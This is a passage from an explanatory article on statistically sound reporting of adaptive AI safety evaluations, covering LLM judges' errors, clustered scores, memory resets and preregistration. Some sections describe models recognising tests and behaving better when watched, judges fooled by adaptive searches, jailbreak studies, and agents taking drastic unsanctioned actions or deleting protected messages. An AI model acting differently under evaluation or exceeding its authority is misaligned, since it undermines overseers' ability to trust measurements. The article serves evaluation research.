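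Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches a similar rule for a different correction. This correction takes the average of the human score minus the judge score on a random labeled sample and adds it to the judge's overall average. By this rule, the judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.33, which is between the two thresholds.

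Such a judge can still help select which transcripts people read. If people read all 80 flagged transcripts and a random 200 of the other 920, each failure in the sample of 200 counts as 4.6 failures. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if people read 280 transcripts chosen at random. This method needs no assumptions about the judge's error rates.

### What Bloom's validation supports

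Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge by labeling 40 transcripts by hand and having 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. The estimate is probably also a little too high, because it is the best of 11 results on the same transcripts (the winner's curse).

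The validation is good evidence that the judge can tell transcripts with a lot of the behavior from those with little. Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently at the two ends of the scale, and the researchers found no systematic error in the few large disagreements. But the transcripts covered 12 behaviors, so there were only three or four for each, far too few to show that the judge works for any particular behavior.

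A correlation also doesn't provide the sensitivity and specificity that the correction needs. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would rank them perfectly but push many of them over Bloom's threshold of 7. Even if 30 of the 40 transcripts were clean and the judge flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could be as high as 12%, so false alarms alone could account for an elicitation rate of 8%.

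High agreement between a judge and humans can give false confidence. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on raw numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when the two agreed "almost perfectly" by common measures. This is probably because a precise judge's scores have little random noise to mask a small, consistent bias. Arawjo also notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the examples used for tuning from those used for validation. Gupta and colleagues finished the judge's instructions before labeling their 40 transcripts, but they had refined those instructions using the mistakes of the two models that scored best.

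### Adaptive search finds the judge's mistakes

A search for flagged rollouts may find only false alarms. Suppose the office agent never does anything unauthorized and the judge wrongly flags 5% of rollouts. An auditor that tries 50 independent scenarios has a 92% chance of getting at least one flag. If the judge made a systematic error, such as the earlier confusion of archiving with deletion, variations of that scenario will probably produce more false flags.

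For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labeled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they confirmed only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it also describes harmless ratings as the most common, which supports the counts.)

One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. They also found that the outputs didn't consistently become more harmful as the attacks progressed.

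These results show how many flags were wrong, but not how many harmful outputs the judge missed, because people labeled only flagged outputs. The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a balanced subset. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. The four judges' performance on this subset overstates how bad judges usually are, since outputs that have already fooled one judge are harder than average to judge, but an adaptive search selects for such outputs.

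The evaluator has to calibrate the judge on a random sample of transcripts from the search itself, including some that the judge passed. If the evaluator measures a rate on fresh rollouts of the scenarios the search found, the sample should come from those rollouts, because they can trigger the same mistakes by the judge. Lee and colleagues' correction allows the labeled set to contain a larger share of failures than the test does, but assumes the judge's error rates are the same in both.

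Suppose the judge has a specificity of 95% on ordinary office transcripts but only 80% on the wrong-mailbox scenarios that the search favored, with a sensitivity of 90% on both. If it flags 25% of the wrong-mailbox rollouts, the corrected failure rate is 23.5% using the 95% specificity but 7.1% using the 80% specificity.

### Scores that share a seed

The 1,086 scores per model in Anthropic's Petri 2.0 comparison include six for each seed, from two auditors and three judges. These six tend to be high or low together, because some seeds give a model far more opportunity to misbehave than others. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scores in a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $m$ scores has variance

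$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence increases the variance. With six scores per seed and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The 1,086 scores contain as much information as $1086/3.5 \approx 310$ independent ones, and the correct standard error is 1.9 times the one that assumes independence.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly repeated results on the same task resemble one another. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. At those two values, Petri's scores would be equivalent to 431 and 223 independent scores, respectively.

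The correlations within a seed don't have to be equal. Different judges' scores of the same transcript are probably more alike than scores of transcripts from different auditors. If the correlation were 0.8 within a transcript and 0.3 between transcripts from the same seed, the design effect would again be 3.5, because each score has two others from the same transcript and three from the seed's other transcript.

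More scores per seed would add little. With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited auditors and judges would provide the equivalent of at most 362 independent scores. Running the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which ten ratings of an item by one model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Only adding new seeds can keep reducing the uncertainty that comes from the choice of seeds.

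The simplest solution is to average the six scores for each seed and calculate the standard error from the 181 averages. The evaluator then doesn't need to know the correlation. If some seeds have missing scores, or the evaluator wants to know how much of the variation comes from seeds, auditors and judges, the mixed models that NIST describes are more suitable.

Anthropic describes Petri 2.0's published error bars only as 95% confidence intervals and doesn't say how it calculated them, so a reader can't tell whether they account for the shared seeds. By default, Meridian Labs' current version of the software reports a mean and a standard error for each scored dimension. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*, that standard error accounts for clusters only if the evaluator specifies them, although the software averages repeated runs of the same seed first. Anthropic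 may have calculated its published intervals differently. If it treated all 1,086 scores as independent and the correlation between scores from the same seed was 0.5, the correct intervals would be nearly twice as wide.

Some clusters contain more than one seed. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested coding agents with 12 seeds and a reworded version of each. An evaluator should treat these 24 seeds as 12 clusters. With only 12 clusters, the confidence interval should use the *t* distribution, which makes it about 12% wider than one based on the usual 1.96 standard errors.

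Grouping by seed also can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The task was much simpler than judging a safety transcript, but the result shows why agreement between model judges can't replace human labels.

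### Agents that recognize the test

Many models can recognize that they are in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. Suppose the office agent would fail in 2% of rollouts if it always took the situation for real, but fails in only 0.2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of rollouts, whatever the scenario, the measured failure rate will settle at

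$$0.6 \times 0.2\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 0.92\%$$

After 10,000 rollouts, the 95% interval would be about 0.7% to 1.1%, which excludes the 2% the company wants to estimate. More rollouts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Petri 2.0 uses the realism filter and rewritten seeds to reduce evaluation awareness. On Claude models, the two together lowered it by a median of 47.3% relative to the original version. The filter alone lowered it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures count only cases where a model said in its reasoning that it was in a test.

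The changes also unintentionally made several models less likely to take drastic steps on their own initiative. From the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was probably because the planted opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed or ignored them. A lower score may therefore mean that the model never noticed the opportunity. For the office agent, the log should show whether it opened the email that mentions the protected messages. If the agent opened the email in 60 of 100 rollouts and failed in six of those, the evaluator should report both failure rates, 6% of all rollouts and 10% of those where it opened the email.

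Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's stated awareness of testing as a lower bound on its actual awareness, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. They also measured something closer to an upper bound by having a copy of the target read one transcript from an audit and one from real use, then pick the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

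Their main method uses more computation for each of the auditor's messages and tool results. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the target criticizes each one over two rounds of revision, and then the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. This raised the three figures to 26%, 7% and 6%. The audits became more realistic but remained easy to recognize, at least for a model asked to look for the difference.

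More realism also changed which misbehavior the audits brought out. The average score for concerning behavior rose for three of the four targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The realistic audits no longer created such scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work after refusing more open versions of them. Because the scores before and after the change come from different situations, an evaluator can't attribute the whole difference to reduced awareness.

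### Why dropping suspicious rollouts doesn't solve it

Meridian Labs recommends checking each audit's awareness score before interpreting the others, because a model that recognizes a test may change its behavior. However, dropping every rollout in which the agent voiced suspicion changes the estimand to the failure rate among the remaining rollouts, which contain a different mix of scenarios.

Suppose the auditor writes equal numbers of blatant and subtle scenarios, and the agent never fails when it recognizes a test.

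| Scenarios | Agent recognizes the test | Failure rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 80% | 10% |
| Subtle | 10% | 1% |

An agent that never recognized a test would fail in 5.5% of rollouts. The measured rate is 1.45%, and dropping the recognized rollouts raises it to only 2.6%, because 82% of the remaining rollouts are subtle ones. The evaluator could recover the 5.5% by calculating the failure rate among the remaining rollouts for each kind of scenario and averaging the two rates. This works only if, within each kind of scenario, recognition is unrelated to how the agent would otherwise have behaved, and if the agent always voices its suspicion. Neither condition is likely to be exactly true.

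Filtering out rollouts with voiced suspicion is even riskier when comparing models, because a model whose reasoning is hidden will appear less suspicious and lose fewer rollouts. Ahlqvist and colleagues could read full reasoning for Sonnet 4.6, only summaries for Opus 4.8, and sometimes nothing for GPT-5.5. The evaluator should therefore report the rate for all rollouts first, then the rates with and without voiced suspicion as a diagnostic.

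Petri's realism filter avoids this problem because it acts before the target sees a message. It doesn't discard rollouts based on the target's reaction, so rollouts that start from scratch remain independent. The filter's setting is part of the frozen procedure. In the current version, the filter is off by default, and switching it on sets a minimum realism score of 0.6.

### Agents that remember earlier rollouts

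Some agents keep notes or files between sessions, so one rollout can change the next even if the auditor never adapts. Suppose the office agent starts with a 10% chance of deleting protected messages in each rollout. The first time it does, a simulated manager complains, and the agent saves a note to check for legal holds and never makes the mistake again. It will almost certainly fail exactly once, so the measured rate will be 1% over 100 rollouts and 0.1% over 1,000. Both figures understate the 10% risk that the agent poses in an office where nobody has complained yet.

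Resetting the agent restores independence between runs. Before each rollout, a program should return the agent's memory, the mailbox, the shared files and any other stored data to a saved state, and start a new conversation. If a provider stores memory on its own servers, the evaluator may need a new account for each rollout. Petri can save and reuse model responses, which can also make runs dependent, so the evaluator should leave that option off when repeated runs are meant to be fresh draws.

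The saved state also determines which failure rate the evaluation estimates. Starting with an empty memory gives the rate on the agent's first day, but employees may mostly use agents with months of notes. To estimate the rate in normal use, the company could collect memory states from a pilot program and draw one at random for each rollout.

If the company wants to know how memory changes the agent's behavior, it should treat each sequence of requests as one rollout. It could run 30 sequences of 50 requests, resetting the agent only between sequences, and calculate the interval from the 30 sequence averages. If the requests are in random order, comparing early and late ones would show whether the agent becomes safer or more dangerous with experience.

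When a reset is impossible, the betting tests described earlier can still provide evidence of failure. Each bet only has to be fair or unfavorable to the gambler given everything that has happened so far, including what the agent remembers. If the gambler's money reaches $20, the company can reject the hypothesis that the agent's chance of failure stayed at or below 1% throughout. The result applies only to that history, and an agent with different memories could be safer or more dangerous.

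## Reporting an adaptive evaluation

Suppose a company announces that its office agent had no failures in 600 rollouts. Those rollouts might be the only measurement of a finished agent, the fifth measurement after four disappointing ones, or the last failure-free stretch of a long search. The announcement would be the same in each case, so readers need a description of the whole procedure, including its unsuccessful parts, to know what the result supports.

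### What to disclose

The evaluator should include at least the following.

- State the claim, the quantity measured and the population it covers. Otherwise most readers will assume that a failure rate applies to deployment.
- Give the exact versions of the target, auditor and judge. For the target, include the system prompt, tools, reasoning settings and provider, and whether its safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance for outside evaluators mentioned in the opening section.
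- Explain what adapted to what. This determines whether an ordinary confidence interval is valid.
- Give the search budget in attempts. Finding 37 failures in 2,000 rollouts is very different from finding 37 in 200,000, and a transcript with five branches contains five attempts.
- List the scenarios the auditor tried and dropped, and count the excluded rollouts. If an evaluator discards 40 of 640 measured rollouts for technical reasons and sees no failures in the rest, up to 6% of the rollouts could still have been failures.
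- State the stopping rule and when the evaluator chose it.
- Give the date on which the evaluator froze the procedure, so that readers can check that nothing changed after the first measured rollout.
- Count every earlier use of the test material and every version measured. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 600 rollouts cleanly. If a company measures five such versions, it has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.
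- Describe how people checked the judge, on which transcripts, and how many mistakes of each kind they found.
- Describe the fixes that developers made after seeing failures, and what they saw.

Most of this is easy to compile if the evaluator records it during the work. The International Network recommends labeling each run as debugging, development or final, and recording which settings the evaluator tried and discarded. Without these labels, an evaluator may be unable to tell months later whether a run counted as an earlier use.

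Results for each scenario are also more useful than totals alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, contrasts agents that always fail on the same tasks with agents that fail unpredictably. Both could have a 30% failure rate, but a company can block the tasks on which an agent always fails. Readers can also use the results for each scenario to fit mixed models, as NIST did for 22 AI models, to estimate the difficulty of each item and how much each source of variation contributes.

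### A complete report

In this invented example, an auditor searches version 2.0 of the office agent for failures and finds 37 in 2,000 rollouts. The developers retrain the agent, and version 2.1 has no failures in 600 fresh, independent rollouts from a frozen generator.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Rate of unauthorized actions by version 2.1 under generator G; not an estimate for employees' requests |
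| Result | 0 failures in 600 rollouts; 95% upper bound 0.5% |
| Search | 2,000 rollouts of version 2.0 in 64 families of scenarios; the auditor chose each scenario after seeing earlier results |
| Failures found | 52 flagged by the judge, 37 confirmed by people: a manager's deadline (14), an approval naming the wrong mailbox (11), a legal hold announced only by email (8), an outside address resembling an internal one (4) |
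| Fix | Retraining on the 37 transcripts and 400 variations; the training team did not see generator G or its scenarios |
| Freeze | All components, settings and the sample size final on March 3; first measured rollout on March 4 |
| Generator G | Each of the four families has a one-sixth chance of selection, ordinary office tasks one-third; same auditor model as in the search |
| Adaptation during measurement | Simulated colleagues react within a rollout; the agent's memory and the mailbox are reset between rollouts |
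| Stopping rule | 600 completed rollouts, whatever the results |
| Exclusions | 12 further rollouts in which the mailbox failed to load before the agent's first action |
| Earlier uses | None; no other retrained version measured |
| Judge check | People read 300 random unflagged transcripts from the search and 200 random transcripts from the measurement, and found no missed failures |
| Awareness of testing | Agent voiced suspicion in 48 of the 600 rollouts |

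(A real report would also give the full model versions and settings.)

The 0.5% upper bound comes from the rule of three and covers generator G's mix as a whole. Each of the four families came up about 100 times, so the upper bound for any one of them is about 3%. A company that cares mainly about legal holds should use the 3% bound.

The bound also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure. The judge passed 1,948 search transcripts, and people read 300 of them without finding a failure. This is compatible with up to 17 missed failures, in which case the judge would have caught only 37 of 54, or 69%. With that sensitivity, the upper bound would rise to 0.7%. Version 2.1 might also fail in subtler ways than version 2.0 did, so people also read 200 of the new transcripts. Those 200 readings alone give an upper bound of 1.5%.

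The 12 exclusions don't bias the results because the mailbox failed before the agent could act. If the evaluator had instead excluded rollouts that "went off track" halfway through, readers would need to see those transcripts.

The entry on awareness counts the 48 rollouts in which the agent remarked that it might be in a test. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks alongside the results. Excluding these rollouts would raise the bound only to 0.54%, but the agent may have suspected a test in many of the other 552 without saying so, which the numbers can't fully account for.

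The same auditor model wrote the scenarios for both the search and the measurement, and the developers trained version 2.1 on the failures found in the search. Version 2.1 may therefore have learned to recognize the auditor's way of writing about legal holds. A separately designed test would help rule this out.

### Three misleading sentences and their corrections

Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of statement that people often confuse. A *descriptive* statement reports what happened in the test, an *inferential* claim extends the result to a wider population, and an *evaluative* claim judges that one system or method is better or safer. They point out that an evaluative claim requires both good evidence about the quantity measured and a good reason to treat that quantity as a measure of safety, so a company's statement about version 2.1 could be misleading even if all its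 numbers were correct.

"Our agent no longer takes unauthorized actions" is a claim about every future action, based only on a sample in which no failures were flagged. An accurate version would be: "In 600 fresh rollouts of version 2.1 from a frozen generator, the judge flagged no unauthorized actions. With 95% confidence, the failure rate under that generator is below 0.5%, assuming the judge misses no failures."

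An accurate report would say, "A search of version 2.0 found 37 failures in 2,000 rollouts, and version 2.1 had none in 600 rollouts of a different test, so we can't say how much the failure rate fell." The claim "Retraining reduced the failure rate from 1.9% to zero" would be inaccurate. The 1.9% is 37 divided by 2,000, but the auditor chose scenarios to find failures, so a longer or more skillful search could have produced a very different figure.

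Running the old version, 2.0, on 600 scenarios from generator G would fix this. The difference would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test only if version 2.0 failed at least five of them. If the two versions were equally reliable, all five failures would come from version 2.0 only one time in 32.

The company should not write "Employees can expect fewer than one unauthorized action in 200 requests," because generator G's mix of scenarios has no known relation to the requests employees send. Real requests may not be easier than the test scenarios, even though two-thirds of the scenarios came from families that had caused trouble, because employees will also send kinds of request that the generator never writes. The company should instead write: "We have not estimated the failure rate in use. The 0.5% limit applies only to our generator's mix of scenarios."

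Many readers, such as managers and journalists, want one number and will skip the table. The company should give them the upper bound from the frozen measurement and name the agent version and the generator in the same sentence. It shouldn't use the number of failures found in the search as the headline, because that number depends on how hard the auditor looked. It also shouldn't pool the two stages into "37 failures in 2,600 tests," which mixes two versions of the agent and two ways of choosing scenarios.

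A single total also doesn't show how bad the failures were. Princeton University's comment recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity, because an occasional disaster can be worse than frequent trivial errors. If nine of the 37 failures permanently destroyed messages and the other 28 moved messages to the wrong folder, the company should report this breakdown alongside the total.

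### What Anthropic disclosed about Petri 2.0

Developers usually publish safety results in a research post or in a *system card*, a document that is released with a model and describes its tests. Anthropic's post about Petri 2.0, dated January 22, 2026, shows how much a careful developer reports. Petri 2.0's realism filter resembles those in the internal auditing tools that Anthropic used for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 system cards.

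The post describes its measurements well. Anthropic names both auditors and all three judges, gives the number of seeds, transcripts and scores, shows 95% intervals, and includes every scoring dimension in an appendix. It also says that the Anthropic and OpenAI models ran without extended reasoning by default, to try to elicit more varied behavior, so the scores may not apply to a product with reasoning turned on. Anthropic also warns that the charts for the realism changes exclude the 70 new seeds, so they don't show results for the released version.

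Naming the judges lets readers notice a possible bias. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the three judges and one of the two best-performing targets, and GPT-5.1 both conducted conversations and scored them. Averaging the three judges' scores limits each judge's influence, but reporting each judge's scores separately would show whether any favored its own developer's models.

The post has less detail on how the seeds were developed, and Anthropic doesn't report how many drafts the developers discarded or which models they tested each one on. The post also doesn't compare the judges with human labels or give a formula for the intervals. The example transcripts show only one branch of each conversation, so readers can't count the attempts behind them. Anthropic does say that these examples "were not chosen to represent unambiguously concerning behaviors," so readers at least know not to treat them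 as typical or as the worst cases.

These gaps matter little for Anthropic's main use of the scores, which is comparing models on one set of seeds. They would matter much more if someone used the same scores to support a claimed failure rate or a decision to release a model. OpenAI's researchers compared the predictions from their simulated deployment study with what happened after release, a kind of evidence that Petri's scores lack.

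### What official guidance requires

No official guidance listed here was written for adaptive safety tests, although several documents cover parts of the problem.

In the United States, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. The Princeton comment describes the draft's three reporting practices as analyzing statistical uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. According to the draft, the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, and releasing transcripts is an emerging practice. An evaluator could follow all of this and still omit the search budget, because the draft is written for ordinary benchmarks, which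 have no search.

A later draft from NIST (2026), AI 200-2, describes a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon. The comment period ran from August 7 to October 6.

The International Network's July 2026 guidance is more specific about adaptation by the evaluator. It recommends separate sets of items, with 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for final evaluation. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that absolute size usually matters more. It does for rare failures, because an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate requires about 600 final items without a failure. A company following the percentages would therefore need 2,000 to 3,000 items in total.

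The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a broader standard. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The worked report does well on internal validity, since readers can see why the 600 rollouts support the bound. It doesn't establish that the results carry over to real use (external validity), because nothing connects generator G to employees' requests. To reproduce the results, another evaluator would need the generator, the settings and access to version 2.1.

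Drug regulators have the most detailed rules for adaptation. ICH's draft guideline E20 defines an adaptive design as one whose possible changes are in the protocol before the trial starts. A change that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results falls outside the definition. Before the trial, ICH expects researchers to specify and justify:

- the number and timing of interim analyses, and the methods for producing interim results
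- the type of adaptation and the rule they expect to follow
- the main analysis for each estimand, including every estimand they might later select
- the measures that protect the integrity of the trial, such as limits on who sees interim results

By this definition, an auditor who improvises is not running an adaptive design. The auditor's search is closer to an exploratory trial, and the frozen measurement that follows is closer to a confirmatory trial. ICH advises researchers to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and to consider whether to run further exploratory trials first.

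ICH also distinguishes changes made with knowledge of the treatment results from changes made without it. If researchers adjust the sample size without that knowledge, under a rule stated in advance, readers can be more confident that the results didn't influence the adjustment. In the worked report, the evaluator could replace the 12 crashed rollouts before anyone looked at the judge's scores.

Drug companies do not yet have to follow E20. ICH's members endorsed the draft on June 25, 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published ICH's text as draft guidance that September, marked "Not for implementation." Existing regional guidance remains valid until there is a final version. In the United States, that is the FDA's November 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, according to MedPath's *ICH Releases Draft E20 Guideline on Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs*. The final guideline that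 ICH's assembly adopted in June 2026 was an annex on good clinical practice, not E20, and the next assembly is on November 17 and 18, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

### Does preregistration slow discovery?

*Preregistration* means recording the methods and objectives before collecting the data. An auditor might reasonably object that nobody can list in advance the ideas a good search will produce, and that writing protocols takes time away from testing. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a similar complaint from drug companies. They praised E20 overall but objected to having to justify their use of adaptive designs, because this seemed to take more effort than justifying an ordinary trial.

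The objection holds for the search, which needs a log but no protocol. In the worked example, the auditor could run the first 2,000 rollouts however they liked. Only the 600 measured rollouts needed a plan, which would fit on a page.

Even a confirmatory test can start before its later stages are designed. The combination tests described earlier allow this for a second stage, and Brannath and Fischer describe a version in which the number of stages need not be fixed in advance. The protocol then becomes a series of short, dated entries, each written before the rollouts it covers.

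The International Network's definition of preregistration also includes drafting the report of results before the evaluator gets access to the model. This takes little effort for a simple measurement. The company could write in advance that no failures in 600 rollouts would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, one failure 0.8% and three failures 1.3%, and say which of these bounds it would accept for release. That would make it harder for the company to dismiss a failure as a glitch afterwards.

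A drawback of freezing the procedure is that if the auditor discovers a fifth family of failures on March 5, the evaluator can't add it to the measurement already under way. The company should still report it immediately as proof that the agent can fail in this way, and delay the release if the failure is serious. Preregistration prevents the company only from changing what the 0.5% refers to.

### Disclosure without exposing the test

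Published scenarios may end up in the training data of later models, either the developer's own or a competitor's. The International Network suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private to reduce this contamination. Publishing transcripts of successful attacks can also show other people how to carry them out.

But transcripts contain evidence that final accuracy scores leave out. When the Princeton researchers went through transcripts of agents handling customer service requests in the τ-bench benchmark, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. They consider transcripts a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

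Most items on the disclosure list create no such conflict, because nobody can train a model on the number of rollouts, the stopping rule, the date of the freeze or the judge's error rate. The company can publish these in full and show the scenarios and transcripts to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Once it retires a scenario, it can also release its transcripts, leaving out any text that would work as an attack on other systems.

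A *sealed protocol* lets an evaluator show that the plan came before the measurement without revealing the plan in advance. The evaluator runs the written protocol through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the resulting short string of characters before the measurement. Finding a different document that gives the same string is practically impossible, so anyone who later receives the protocol can recompute the string and confirm that nothing changed. If the protocol is short enough for someone to guess its contents and check the guess against the string, the evaluator should add a long random number to it before hashing.

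A company could abuse this by sealing many protocols and opening only the one that gave a favorable result. If it ran 20 separate measurements on agents that all had a failure rate of 0.5%, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no failures in at least one of them. An outside registrar should therefore number the sealed protocols, and the company should eventually account for all of them, including those it abandoned.

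The company can also have an outside laboratory keep the scenarios, run the agent and return only a verdict. Clinical trials often do something similar, with an independent committee that sees interim results while the sponsor doesn't. A US government program, NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, already works somewhat like this. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers never see. NIST calls itself a neutral third party and says the arrangement reduces the risk that test data end up in training. Bordoloi (2026) reported in August that organizations can also submit proprietary datasets for such tests.

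The program's first tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help a company that wants to test an office agent. Testing an agent would also require the laboratory to run the agent's tools and a simulated office, which is much more work than scoring answers about images. An outside holdout becomes less reliable with repeated use, as any holdout does, so the laboratory has to limit how often each developer can submit, and it has to publish the number of attempts along with the verdict.
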